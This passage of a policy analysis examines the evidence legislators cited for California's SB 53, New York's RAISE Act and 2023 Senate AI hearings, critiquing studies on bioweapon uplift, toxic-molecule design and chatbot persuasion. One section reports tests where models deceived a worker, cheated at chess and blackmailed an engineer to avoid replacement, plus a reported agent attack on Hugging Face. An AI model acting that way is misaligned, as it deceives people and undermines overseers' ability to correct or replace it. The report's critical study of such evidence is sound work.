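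She also asked why the large platforms had taken no position. Wiener said he could not speak for them and that they "weren't here today". Minutes earlier, a lobbyist for Anthropic had registered the company's support. Anthropic had written to the committee that the bill would formalise practices that it and its competitors already followed, and would stop them from cutting back on safety disclosures to compete. The letter is good evidence that large developers could comply cheaply. It also implies the law would change little at first for companies that kept their promises.

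The committee passed the bill by 12 votes to 1. The later press release from Wiener's office quoted the governor's experts, who had found that evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown since March, and that companies' own reports revealed "concerning capability jumps". The release also included Stuart Russell's statement that AI companies faced fewer legal requirements than sandwich shops.

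### The signing message

Newsom began *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) by saying that the bill would establish state oversight of advanced AI. He wrote that it would strengthen California's ability to "monitor, evaluate, and respond to critical safety incidents". GovTech quoted him more fully as adding that the state could then act quickly to protect public safety, cybersecurity and national security. A year earlier, Newsom had wanted evidence before he would accept a law, but he valued SB 53 partly because it would help the state collect evidence.

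The law also addresses his demand for rules that keep pace with the technology by requiring the Department of Technology to recommend updates each year, based on technical developments and international standards (California Governor's Office, 2025). The Legislature may ignore these recommendations. His complaint that SB 1047 overlooked smaller, specialised models also applies to SB 53, which keeps the 10²⁶ threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

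## What the experiments cited for SB 53 had shown

In their July 2025 analysis of SB 53, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described 11 model tests. Most of the descriptions are broadly accurate, but they leave out limits that legislators would have needed to know to judge the results. On weapons and manipulation, the staff relied mainly on three studies: a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a drug company's experiment with its own software, and a randomised trial of chatbot persuasion. None of the three studies tested a model that was at the frontier in July 2025.

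| | MIT exercise | Drug-design study | Persuasion trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2023 | 2022 | 2024, in the version the staff cited |
| Who ran it | Researchers from MIT and two biosecurity organisations | A small company in North Carolina, with two outside co-authors | Researchers in Switzerland and Italy |
| Sample | Three groups of three or four people | One program, run overnight | 820 people |
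| Comparison group | None | None | People who debated other people |
| What it measured | What chatbots told the groups in an hour | Toxicity as predicted by software | Agreement with an opponent after a short debate |

### The MIT exercise

In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023), Soice, Rocha and colleagues asked non-scientists on an MIT course to find out whether chatbots would help untrained people cause a pandemic. The participants worked in groups, each sharing one computer, and questioned GPT-4, Bing, Bard and other chatbots for an hour. The paper is based on what the groups then reported they had learned. The chatbots had suggested four pathogens and directed the groups to published methods and commercial services.

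The paper calls this a "qualitative classroom exercise", without the repeated prompts and detailed records of a rigorous experiment. A more serious weakness is that participants could also use search engines on their own devices during the hour, and no group attempted the task with a search engine alone, so nobody can tell how much the chatbots added. The students were also not typical novices, since the paper describes them as highly intelligent and they had already heard experts discuss biological risks.

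Soice and colleagues wrote that chatbots could not yet guide non-experts through the whole process, and that none of the four pathogens was especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic. They blamed gaps in public knowledge about pathogens more than any weakness in the chatbots, which makes these findings less reassuring.

The staff left out all these qualifications, although they wrote that chatbots could enable such attacks "at least in theory". They also wrote that the chatbots "generated detailed protocols", but in the paper the chatbots pointed to protocols that scientists had already published. The staff added that the chatbots gave advice on how to disperse the pathogens, which the paper's results do not mention.

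The staff understated the problem when they wrote that the students had "circumvented safeguards". Two of the three groups needed to do so only occasionally, and the third met no refusals.

The staff concluded from the exercise that language models "could lower barriers" to sensitive knowledge. The exercise supports this only as a possibility, because showing that a barrier is lower requires a comparison, and the exercise made none. It is better evidence for the narrower claim that the safeguards of early 2023 did little to stop people from getting this information. The final law excludes publicly available material, so even this information might not have counted under it.

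### Later evidence on novices and biology

In June 2023, it was still an "open question" whether chatbots were better than search engines at teaching topics that serve both research and harm, according to *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023). The paper gave reasons to expect that chatbots would be better: they can combine many sources, adapt explanations to beginners and raise points that users did not know to ask about. The staff made much the same argument two years later, also without a measurement to support it.

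Some evidence existed by then, and it pointed the other way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that a US commission on biotechnology had concluded that, as of late 2024, AI models did not meaningfully increase the risk of biological weapons beyond what internet access already allowed. The review cautions that results from 2023 models are weak evidence about later ones. The staff quoted OpenAI's April 2025 warning that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help, but did not mention the commission's conclusion, which bore directly on their comparison with search engines. Both statements could be true because they concern models of different ages, and legislators would have learned more from seeing them together.

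Much stronger evidence for the staff's claim came after SB 53 became law. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured how access to language models affected novices' performance on biology tasks done on a computer. Novices with access performed substantially better, often as well as experts or better, and the models' safeguards did not meaningfully impede them. The exercise the staff had cited listed what chatbots said but did not measure whether they improved anyone's performance.

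Computer tasks do not test practical laboratory work. A novice who can plan a procedure or answer a question about it may lack the skill and practice to carry it out. The 2026 results therefore show that models can give novices expertise, but not that those novices could make a weapon.

The study also recommends that governments and developers either show that released models do not make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or add much stronger safeguards before wide release, neither of which SB 53 requires.

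### Forty thousand molecules

The drug-design study began when organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, which looks for treatments for rare diseases, to speak about how its kind of software could be misused. The company's researchers set a program that normally avoids toxic molecules to look for them instead. In less than six hours, the program produced 40,000 molecules that met their criteria, according to *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a presentation by Ekins, the company's chief executive, that reproduces the first page of the 2022 article. The molecules included known chemical weapons and new molecules that the software predicted would be more toxic.

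Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the researchers worried that they had already crossed an ethical line and stopped there. They also withheld details of their method from the article, though its reviewers could see them. These decisions were responsible, but they left the predictions unconfirmed and made the work harder for outsiders to check.

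Two scientists who had no part in the study disagreed about its importance. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University said that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what seemed possible in theory might not work in practice. She thought regulation could be premature without evidence that the technology could readily help someone develop a weapon. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that generating so many candidates so easily could still speed up the process. The study measured only the design step, so its importance depends on whether weapon-makers find it harder to design a molecule or to produce one.

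The staff called the molecules "potential chemical warfare agents" and referred to the "potential lethality" of the new ones. The word "potential" is a fair caution, but readers can't tell from it that the toxicity figures came from software.

The study also tested software that SB 53 would not have covered. The staff described it under the heading "Risks of Frontier Models", but the software was a specialised tool that ran on one ordinary computer. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* had aimed to separate the risks of language models from those of specialised design tools, but the staff combined them. The experiment supports only the possibility that frontier models pose similar risks. It better supports the point Newsom made about smaller, specialised models when he vetoed SB 1047.

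### The persuasion trial

The persuasion trial was the best designed of the three studies. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) randomly assigned 820 Americans, recruited online, to debate either another person or GPT-4. In some debates, one side received basic facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation. Each debate lasted about ten minutes and addressed one of 30 questions, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

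When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents, their odds of ending the debate in closer agreement with it were 81.7% higher than in debates between people who had no such information. Without that information, the increase was 21.3%, which was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.31). People who received the same kind of information showed no clear gain in persuasiveness.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), a journal version with 900 participants, appeared two months before the July analysis. Its results were nearly the same, with an 81.2% increase in odds for GPT-4 with personal information. This does not mean that 81.2% more people were persuaded. Two equally persuasive debaters have odds of 1 to 1, and raising the odds by 81.2% makes them 1.812 to 1, a probability of 64.4%. So when one debater was more persuasive than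 the other, it was GPT-4 about 64% of the time. On the five-point scale, GPT-4's average advantage was about a third of a point.

The staff wrote that chatbots "can be more persuasive than humans, particularly when they have access to personal information". The first half is accurate for GPT-4 with personal information. The word "particularly" implies a separate claim, that GPT-4 was more persuasive with the information than without it. Supporting that claim requires comparing the two conditions directly, because one result can be statistically significant and another not even when the difference between them is small enough to be due to chance.

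Salvi and colleagues tested that difference in the journal version and reported that it was significant, with a *p*-value of 0.04. In September 2026 they found a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives the correct value as 0.07, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Personal information raised the estimated odds by 48.7%, but the range of plausible values ran from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. The estimate still favours personalisation, but the trial had too few participants to settle the question. The trial's main finding, that GPT-4 with personal information outperformed people, did not change.

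The staff then went well beyond the trial's findings, suggesting that "large swaths of the population could be highly susceptible" to the messages of a few powerful actors. The trial measured opinions immediately after one short debate, so it could not show whether any change lasted. On topics where people held strong opinions, GPT-4's advantage was not statistically significant. Participants also recognised GPT-4 as an AI about three-quarters of the time, so its success did not depend on passing as human. The staff's next concern was AI passing as human, which they illustrated with the secret experiment on Reddit users. They reported that the chatbots had tried to change people's minds, but not whether they had succeeded.

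Later research strengthened the basic claim about persuasion, but the evidence was still limited at the end of 2025, when *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only seven studies that met its criteria. These studies measured persuasion in different ways, from changes in attitude to ratings of how persuasive a message seemed, and a person can rate a message highly without acting on it.

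Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The study used tougher opponents than the trial the staff cited and measured real behaviour, so it is stronger evidence for their claim that chatbots can be more persuasive than people. It does not show that a few companies could control what a population believes, because people outside an experiment hear competing messages and can stop listening.

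### Deception and resistance to replacement

The staff claimed that some AI systems had shown "rudimentary capabilities to evade human oversight", then cited four tests of general-purpose models on loss of control. All four took place in artificial settings. The staff acknowledged this, and were more open about the limits of these tests than about those of the weapons studies, but they did not mention that the engineer and the affair in the Claude Opus 4 blackmail scenario were invented. One example is enough to show that a system can evade oversight, but not every test was about oversight. GPT-4 deceived a worker it was trying to hire, and the chess models cheated an opponent, which supports the weaker claim that models sometimes use dishonest means to complete a task. The tests in which a model faced replacement are more relevant. The staff explained the behaviour in those tests as a desire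 for self-preservation, but that is an interpretation and was not directly observed.

Legislators most needed to know how often the models behaved this way. The staff wrote that models "sometimes" tried to cheat at chess and gave no frequency for the other tests. Their description would fit a model that attempts blackmail in one run out of a thousand as well as one that does so in most runs, but the two would call for different responses. The tests suggest that models could behave this way outside the laboratory, and the staff presented this as a possibility. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 provided direct evidence of dangerous behaviour outside a test.

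### From the laboratory to the committee

Seven of the 11 tests were already public in June 2024, when staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote their analysis of SB 1047, but the staff included none of them. The seven include all three studies of weapons and persuasion, GPT-4's deception of the worker, and the boat-racing game. The increase in the number of model tests cited from one bill to the next therefore came more from what the staff chose to include than from new science. Loss of control is the exception, because the tests involving replacement, chess and blackmail were all new.

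The staff cited preprints for four of the 11 tests, documents published by AI companies for three, and a magazine, a popular book, a Stanford law school web page and a scientific journal for one each. The journal item, the drug-design study, had appeared as a comment rather than a full research article. The staff cited the preprint of the persuasion trial even though the journal version was available.

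Some of the research probably reached the staff second-hand. Their account of the drug-design study cites the original article but closely follows *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023), which the Center for AI Safety produced for a wide audience in a deliberately simplified style. Both the overview and the staff's analysis describe a system altered to "reward, rather than penalize, toxicity". The original article reported 40,000 molecules that met a scoring threshold. The overview calls them "candidate chemical warfare agents" and the analysis calls them "potential chemical warfare agents", but neither explains that their toxicity was only predicted. The staff may have found the passage in a textbook by Hendrycks, which they quoted twice in the same part of the analysis.

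The abstract of the paper on the MIT exercise already left out the qualifications. It predicts that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible" once scientists identify them, while Soice and colleagues describe their method at the end of the paper. The staff's more cautious "could lower barriers" was an improvement, but a reader who relied on the abstract would not have learned that the exercise had no comparison group.

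The exercise's findings influenced the bill's supporters, but SB 53 requires none of the measures that Soice and colleagues recommended. They wanted outside experts to test models before release, developers to remove dangerous publications from training data, and companies to screen all orders for synthetic DNA. The staff listed these measures in a footnote.

Researchers also took their work directly to officials. In a presentation, Ekins listed a White House briefing in March 2022, talks to international arms-control bodies, a call from the FBI and coverage by more than a dozen news organisations. The result was easy to quote, since people can understand "40,000 molecules in six hours" without knowing chemistry. In the same presentation, Ekins asked whether the team should have published the work at all.

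Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection seldom revisited the experiments they had cited. When they revised their analysis in September 2025, they softened the description of Claude's blackmail but left their accounts of the MIT exercise, the drug-design study and the persuasion trial unchanged. They also slightly broadened a claim about cyberattacks, changing "certain cybersecurity attacks" to "cybersecurity attacks". Salvi and colleagues published their correction 11 months after Newsom signed the bill.

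## New York's RAISE Act

In New York, a bill's sponsors do much of the work that committee staff do in California, and they defend their evidence in floor debate. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. They introduced it in March 2025, and both houses passed it on June 12. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, nearly three months after Newsom signed SB 53. It was the second state law of its kind, according to the page *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

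### What the Legislature passed

The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million, according to the New York State Senate's published text. SB 1047 had used the same thresholds. The New York bill also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation can transfer much of a large model's ability at a small fraction of the cost, so this clause partly addressed the complaint that compute thresholds miss small but capable models.

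The RAISE Act required large developers to write safety and security protocols, test their models and report safety incidents. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* lists maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also notes that SB 53's main duties depend on a company's revenue, whereas New York's bill used spending on training. The bill could therefore cover a company such as Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, which trains large models without selling anything. Spending is the better test for a bill about dangerous abilities, because a model can be dangerous before it earns revenue.

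The bill also used the "unreasonable risk" standard that had been central to SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that this gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" and left the Legislature little say as safety standards developed. Courts routinely apply reasonableness standards, but they usually rely on earlier accidents and industry custom, neither of which would have been available for catastrophes caused by AI.

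MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* reports that the sponsors had removed independent audits and whistleblower protections from the bill before the vote. Bores's office believed that state labour law already covered most or all of the conduct in the whistleblower section. The audits were dropped at a bad time, since five days after the vote Bommasani and colleagues recommended independent assessment in their final report for Newsom.

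### The sponsors' evidence

Gounardes and Bores gave much of their evidence in press statements, which the New York State Senate publishes on its website. The main items follow, sorted by the nine classes.

| Occasion in 2025 | Evidence | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing a federal ban on state AI laws | A warning from leading AI experts, publicised by Oxford University in May 2024 | Expert statement |
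| | Anthropic's published case for targeted regulation | Expert statement |
| Passage of the bill, June | The International AI Safety Report | Expert statement |
| | Reports of misuse from OpenAI and Microsoft | Incident |
| | OpenAI's system card for its o3 and o4-mini models | Developer disclosure |
| | Seatbelts and airbags | Analogy |
| July 31 | Sam Altman's warning about biological threats | Expert statement |
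| August 21 | AI companies' adherence to a European code of practice | Example of another law |
| September 29 | SB 53 | Example of another law |

The reports of misuse, which concerned Chinese surveillance and cybercrime, are the most unusual items, because the 2024 analyses of SB 1047 had cited no incidents. They show that governments and criminals already use general-purpose models for harmful ends, which is a good reason to require incident reports. But they are little evidence of how likely the mass casualties that the bill was written to prevent are, since both kinds of misuse are far smaller in scale.

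In New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*, the RAISE Act's sponsors declared that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, was right to warn about AI-generated bioweapons and that the state had to pass the bill to prevent them. His warning carries some weight because the bill would have regulated his company. But it does not show that a written safety protocol would prevent bioweapons, which the sponsors' argument also required.

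After the vote, the sponsors argued less about danger and more about feasibility. In August, in a statement that the New York State Senate published, they cited the companies' adherence to the European code. This was a strong argument that the bill's demands were manageable, because a company that has agreed to assess and manage serious risks for European regulators can hardly call similar work in New York impossible. In September, they wrote in New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores* (2025) that California's SB 53 made clear that safeguards were "both necessary and possible". The law was good evidence that a large state could enact such safeguards, but it was not evidence that they were necessary, because California's decision was only as sound as the evidence behind it.

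### One speech in the Senate

The Senate spent very little time on the bill, according to New York State Senate's *Regular Session* (2025), the stenographic record for June 12. Gounardes explained his vote after the secretary had already called the roll, so his evidence could have changed few minds. No senator asked him a question. The bill passed 58 to 1, and the one opponent, Senator Cooney, gave no reason.

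Gounardes relied on expert opinion. He said that some of the world's leading computer scientists, and some of the chief executives investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, believed it could do incredible harm. He then cited an article that Anthropic's chief executive had published in the *New York Times* the week before. Gounardes paraphrased it as saying that the company was creating something it did not fully understand and needed government to require a safety plan, guardrails and a way to pull the plug. He named none of the scientists and described no experiment.

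Gounardes also went beyond the public evidence when he said that the technology "right now is fully capable of" creating chemical and biological weapons. Two months earlier, OpenAI had said its models were only "on the cusp" of helping novices make known biological threats. Gounardes had also said a minute before that nobody fully understood what the most advanced systems could do. He might have made a more careful statement if someone had asked him about the difference.

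### Ninety minutes in the Assembly

Bores had a much harder time in the Assembly, where members questioned him for about 90 minutes. Lester Chang asked most directly for proof. He said he could imagine AI being used for marketing, fashion and animation, and could see the danger of scams and the theft of secrets and money. "But I don't see deaths," he said. Bores replied that the concern was bioterrorism, and said he was excited about what AI could do for defence against cyberattacks.

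The best reply to Chang's summary of the opponents' case would have combined a measurement of what models could already do with an argument about what would follow if they improved. Bores could have cited OpenAI's system card, which his co-sponsor's office linked to in its statement on the bill's passage. The card would have shown why a company that knew its own models was worried about them, though it would not have shown any deaths.

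Michael Novakhov asked what problems the bill was meant to prevent. Bores again named bioterrorism, and added that models sometimes resisted being shut down, even to the point of blackmailing their developers. The blackmail occurred in a test, the same one California's staff added to their analysis a month later. A member who did not know the scenario was invented could easily have mistaken it for a real and far more alarming incident at a company.

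The bill defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and Jake Blumencranz asked about an AI system that brought down a plane carrying 87 people. Bores answered that existing liability law would deal with the crash afterwards, while the bill set out which extreme cases developers should plan for. When Blumencranz suggested that the number was a little arbitrary, Bores agreed that any number involves a choice. California's staff gave no reason when they changed the same threshold a month later.

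Other questions concerned the bill's scope. Brian Maher asked whether a company could be punished for sorting a spreadsheet by surname if the order disadvantaged people from some ethnic groups. Bores said it could not, because the bill gave private citizens no right to sue, a spreadsheet did not meet the bill's definition of AI, sorting a list was nowhere near 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of training, and the bill had no clauses about bias. Maher's example was far-fetched, but the reply made clear that the bill did not regulate ordinary software.

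Daniel Norber worried that the bill would frighten people by having the state admit that it needed protection from biological warfare. He mentioned *Terminator 2*, the film Senator Dave Min had joked about in Sacramento. Norber also asked whether existing federal agencies could do the job, and Bores said that was a question for whichever party was running them. Mary Beth Walsh asked whether a federal law would be better. Bores said it would, but he did not concede that regulation was unnecessary.

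Throughout the debate, Bores cited AI companies' requests for regulation. These requests are good evidence that the companies considered some rules tolerable, but weaker evidence of danger, because a company may ask for regulation to reassure customers, constrain its rivals or head off stricter rules.

### One employee and 9,000 startups

Bores told members several times that a memo against the bill estimated that compliance would take one full-time employee. The memo was apparently by Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets. Some listeners thought Bores meant that the AI companies themselves had produced the estimate, which would have made it far more authoritative.

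Bores could fairly cite Rinehart's figure against the bill's opponents, because an opponent has no obvious motive to understate a bill's cost. But Rinehart was an outside analyst who did not run a frontier laboratory. In California, Chris Painter of METR had estimated that safety tests alone could cost several million dollars, much more than one salary. Both figures could be right if large developers would run the tests anyway and the law added only the paperwork.

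The argument holds even if the memo's estimate was far too low. One compliance employee at $500,000 a year, a deliberately generous figure, would cost 0.5% of the $100 million in computing costs that brought a model under the bill. If the memo was off by a factor of ten, compliance would still cost only 5%. This calculation leaves out penalties, delays and the possibility of having to withhold a model, which opponents feared most.

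Opponents also cited New York's 9,000 startups. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a defence of the bill, replied that none of them would have to do anything to comply. The reply is right about direct duties, since a typical startup spends far less than $100 million on training. The relevant figure was the number of companies with a covered model, not the number of startups in the state. Startups could still suffer indirectly if the large models they build on became unavailable, but any estimate of that harm would have to start with how likely that was.

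The AI Alliance (2025), writing on behalf of open-source developers, academics and nonprofits, predicted such a withdrawal. Two days before the vote, it told legislative leaders that the bill would undermine New York's position as a hub for AI. In its summary of the letter, it said the bill would effectively block the release of open-source frontier models in the state, because developers would be liable for uses they could not control. The reasoning is plausible, since someone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot take it back. But the amended law differs too much from the June bill to test whether developers would have withdrawn from New York.

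Some critics complained that the Legislature had rushed the bill through without a public hearing. Its defenders answered that the bill had been public for months and that New York bills do not normally get public hearings. Both sides had a point, but Plural Policy's *S 6953* shows that the final version appeared on June 9, which gave members three days to read it before they voted.

### Long questioning and short hearings

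Bores answered questions for more than ten times as long as the witnesses at California's September hearing were allowed to speak. The extra time helped members understand what the bill covered, who could sue, why its threshold was set where it was, and what one critic thought it would cost, but it added little to the evidence of danger. Bores's two main examples, bioterrorism and blackmail, were already familiar to anyone following the subject, and the questioning did not establish how strong the evidence for either was.

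On the same day, persistent questioning in another New York Senate debate exposed weaknesses in Senator Rachel May's bill to stop employers from charging workers for their training when they leave. Senator George Borrello, whose business employs lifeguards and security guards, asked whether an employer could pay for a truck driver's licence in return for a year's work. May conceded that, technically, the bill would forbid that. Borrello then went through the cost of lifeguard and security training, and another senator extended the objection to volunteer ambulance crews. They could find these weaknesses because they knew the work involved. Few legislators have comparable experience of training or testing a frontier model, so their questions about AI tended to concern things they did know, such as spreadsheets and aeroplanes.

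Outside experts could attend California's short hearings, and the best cost estimate in the SB 1047 record came from Painter's answer to a single question from Jacqui Irwin. In New York's floor debate, answers to technical questions were limited to what the sponsor knew. California's members also had a written analysis. In the July 2025 analysis, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection state on the first page the critics' objection that the evidence is "still too limited to justify regulation", and then quote the International AI Safety Report on the evidence dilemma. In New York, Chang had to raise that objection himself, and he got a shorter answer.

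California's legislators had descriptions of experiments but almost no time to ask about them, while New York's had time for questions but little evidence to examine. Members in either state would probably have learned more about the risks by questioning Painter for ninety minutes with the system cards in front of them.

### The signing and the 2026 amendment

The bill reached Governor Hochul on December 9, almost six months after it passed, and she signed it ten days later (approval memo 76, according to BillTrack50). In New York, a governor who wants changes to a bill often signs it on the understanding that the Legislature will pass a second bill, called a chapter amendment, to make them. The RAISE Act's chapter amendment was A9449, which came before the Legislature in 2026.

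The amendment moved the law closer to California's. Its text, on the New York State Senate's website, uses SB 53's terms "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "frontier developer". Like the California law, it counts a model that evades its developer's control as a source of catastrophic risk and excludes information available elsewhere in much the same form. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

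The wish to be consistent with California best explains this wording. Legislators working only from evidence of risk would probably not have chosen so many of the same terms and exceptions. Uniform rules benefit developers, who can prepare one set of documents for both states. They also bring California's compromises into New York, including those for which California's staff had cited no evidence. But the wish to match SB 53 explains the form of the law better than the decision to enact one, since Hochul could also have avoided any conflict with California by vetoing the bill.

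The exclusion for public information makes marginal risk part of the law. Anyone who applies it to a chatbot's advice about pathogens will need evidence of what a person could have learned without the chatbot, which the MIT exercise cited in California did not measure.

In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors described the signing as a victory over millions of dollars of lobbying by technology companies and claimed a growing consensus among experts. Many experts did support safety rules by then, but the International AI Safety Report had found no agreement among its experts on the pace of AI progress, which partly determines how strict a sensible law should be.

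By September 2026, the sponsors thought AI was advancing faster than governments could respond. In an open letter, Bores, Gounardes and Didech (2026), the last an Illinois state representative, called on all frontier laboratories to agree immediately on a framework for pacing their work, which they said should not replace government action. They also wanted outsiders to be able to verify compliance, although the RAISE Act had lost its own requirement for independent audits before the Legislature voted on it.

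## Congress from the 2023 hearings to the vote on a state-law moratorium

Congress took up frontier AI in 2023, before California or New York did, and began by asking how to regulate it. Two years later, the House voted to bar states for a decade from enforcing most of their AI laws.

A subcommittee of the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee held a series of hearings on AI in 2023. On May 16 it heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, a retired professor of psychology and neuroscience who had long criticised the methods behind chatbots. On July 25 it heard from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired both hearings, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican.

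### What senators and witnesses cited

The printed record of the May hearing, the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), includes a report of more than 1,200 pages from the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which no senator raised in questioning. The table below therefore covers only what people said aloud. It draws on *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush transcript published the day of the hearing, for the May questioning, and on a second official volume from the committee, also titled *Oversight of A.I* (2024), for July.

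| Class | Senators | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Model test | Their own trials of chatbots; a paper on predicting public opinion | Anthropic's study of AI and biological weapons; a study of chatbots that change users' views |
| Incident | A faked picture of Donald Trump's arrest; an image model altered to make sexual pictures without consent | A chatbot's false accusation against a law professor; a suicide |
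| Expert statement | Altman's remark that superhuman AI threatened humanity's existence | Alan Turing's warning in 1951 that machines would take control |
| Expert survey or opinion poll | None | None |
| Forecast | A third of newspapers gone by 2025 | Biological danger in two to three years; human-level AI in a few years or decades |
| Analogy | Social media, the atomic bomb, nuclear power stations, cars, the Gold Rush | Drug approval, aircraft, enriched uranium |
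| Developer disclosure | Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests for self-replication | OpenAI's account of testing GPT-4 |
| Economic figure | 7,800 jobs at IBM; wages of $1.46 to $3.74 an hour for contractors in Kenya | $10 billion a month going into startups that want to build human-level AI |
| Example of another law | The European Union's AI Act, then a draft | The same act; UNESCO's guidelines |

The senators' most original evidence came from chatbots they or their staff had tried. Blumenthal opened the May hearing with recorded remarks that ChatGPT had written and voice-cloning software, trained on his speeches, had read in his voice. Amy Klobuchar's staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and the reply directed voters to an invented address, 1234 Elm Street. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had asked for a song in the style of Garth Brooks.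 Mazie Hirono's staff had generated a speech on abortion in her style, which she thought was "really good".

All of these are model tests, each with a sample size of about one. Klobuchar's is the most useful because it produced a specific falsehood that could keep someone from voting, although one prompt cannot show how often that would happen. Blumenthal's recording proved that cloning a senator's voice was already easy, and in July he said it had frightened many people. None of the tests concerned weapons or loss of control. Senators could test for impersonation with a laptop, but they had no similarly easy way to test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

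Hawley was the only senator in May to discuss a research paper on AI models at any length. The paper reported that a language model trained on a group's preferred media could predict how that group would answer survey questions. Hawley asked whether campaigns or foreign governments could use such a model to manipulate voters, which the paper had not tested. Marcus gave more relevant evidence when he cited an unpublished study, not yet peer reviewed, in which opinionated chatbots had changed their users' views.

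Marcus also described the most serious incidents, including one in which a chatbot seemed to have played a role in a person's suicide. Marcus said it had asked the person, "If you wanted to die, why didn't you do it earlier?" No senator asked about the case. A failure in an ordinary conversation needs different rules from a pandemic, but this was one of the few cases raised in either hearing that involved a death.

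The senators sometimes misread the statements they quoted. Blumenthal read out Altman's remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman replied by talking about jobs. Marcus pointed out that jobs were not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not said what was. When pressed, Altman said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which was vaguer than the remark Blumenthal had quoted.

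### Arguments from social media and nuclear power

In May, at least six senators compared AI with social media. They argued that Congress had left the platforms alone and shielded them from lawsuits over users' posts, and that children had suffered as a result. Dick Durbin said the government's inclination had been to "get out of the way" and that he did not want to repeat the mistake. Wiener made the same argument in California a year later.

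Altman objected to the comparison with social media, saying that a chatbot is a tool one person uses alone and that its output does harm mainly when it spreads through other channels. Marcus drew a legal distinction between reproducing content and generating it. Both points weaken the comparison as a guide to what an AI law should contain, but they don't undermine its main lesson that an industry becomes harder to regulate once people and businesses depend on it. The comparison cannot show how dangerous AI is. Senators who used it were relying on social media harms they considered well established to justify acting on AI harms that were not well established.

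Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power. He said a commission must license a reactor before anyone can build it, and he asked the witnesses whether AI should work the same way. Altman and Marcus agreed. Montgomery wanted rules for particular uses of AI and thought existing agencies could enforce them. Graham doubted that those agencies would be enough for "the most transformative technology maybe ever".

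In July, Russell described nuclear licensing in more detail. He said that designers originally had to show that a reactor would have a major core accident no more than once in 10,000 years, a standard later raised to once in a million years and then to once in 10 million. Engineers can make such calculations because they understand the materials and the design, but Russell said the equivalent understanding of AI was in its infancy. Graham's comparison therefore supports requiring a licence but gives little help in deciding whether to grant one, because an AI regulator in 2023 would have had no accepted way to calculate the risk.

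When John Kennedy of Louisiana asked for specific reforms, Marcus, one of the witnesses, proposed that AI systems pass a safety review, like the Food and Drug Administration's for drugs, before reaching 100 million people. Kennedy called the proposal a good one but wasn't sure he agreed. Blumenthal cited the same agency as a caution, saying that for every success in government regulation, you could think of five failures. His most practical comparison was with aviation. He observed in July that airlines report accidents but AI companies had nowhere to report theirs, and all three witnesses supported a reporting requirement. California and New York later adopted one.

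A year before California's staff analysed SB 1047, Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked Altman how a law should define the systems it covered. Altman said that a threshold of computing power would be easiest, but that he would prefer thresholds based on what a model could do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He gave no figure for either kind of threshold, so his answer was more useful for choosing a type of threshold than for deciding which systems a law should cover.

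Bengio gave the most precise number in either hearing when he said in July that the right regulation might reduce the probability of a "rogue AI" by a factor of 100. He attributed the figure to "my calculations" but did not describe them, and nobody asked him to. A hundredfold reduction is also hard to assess without the starting probability, which he did not give.

### Amodei's forecast about biological weapons

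Amodei made the hearings' most influential forecast. He testified that there was a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI systems would be able to supply the knowledge people lacked for a large-scale biological attack.

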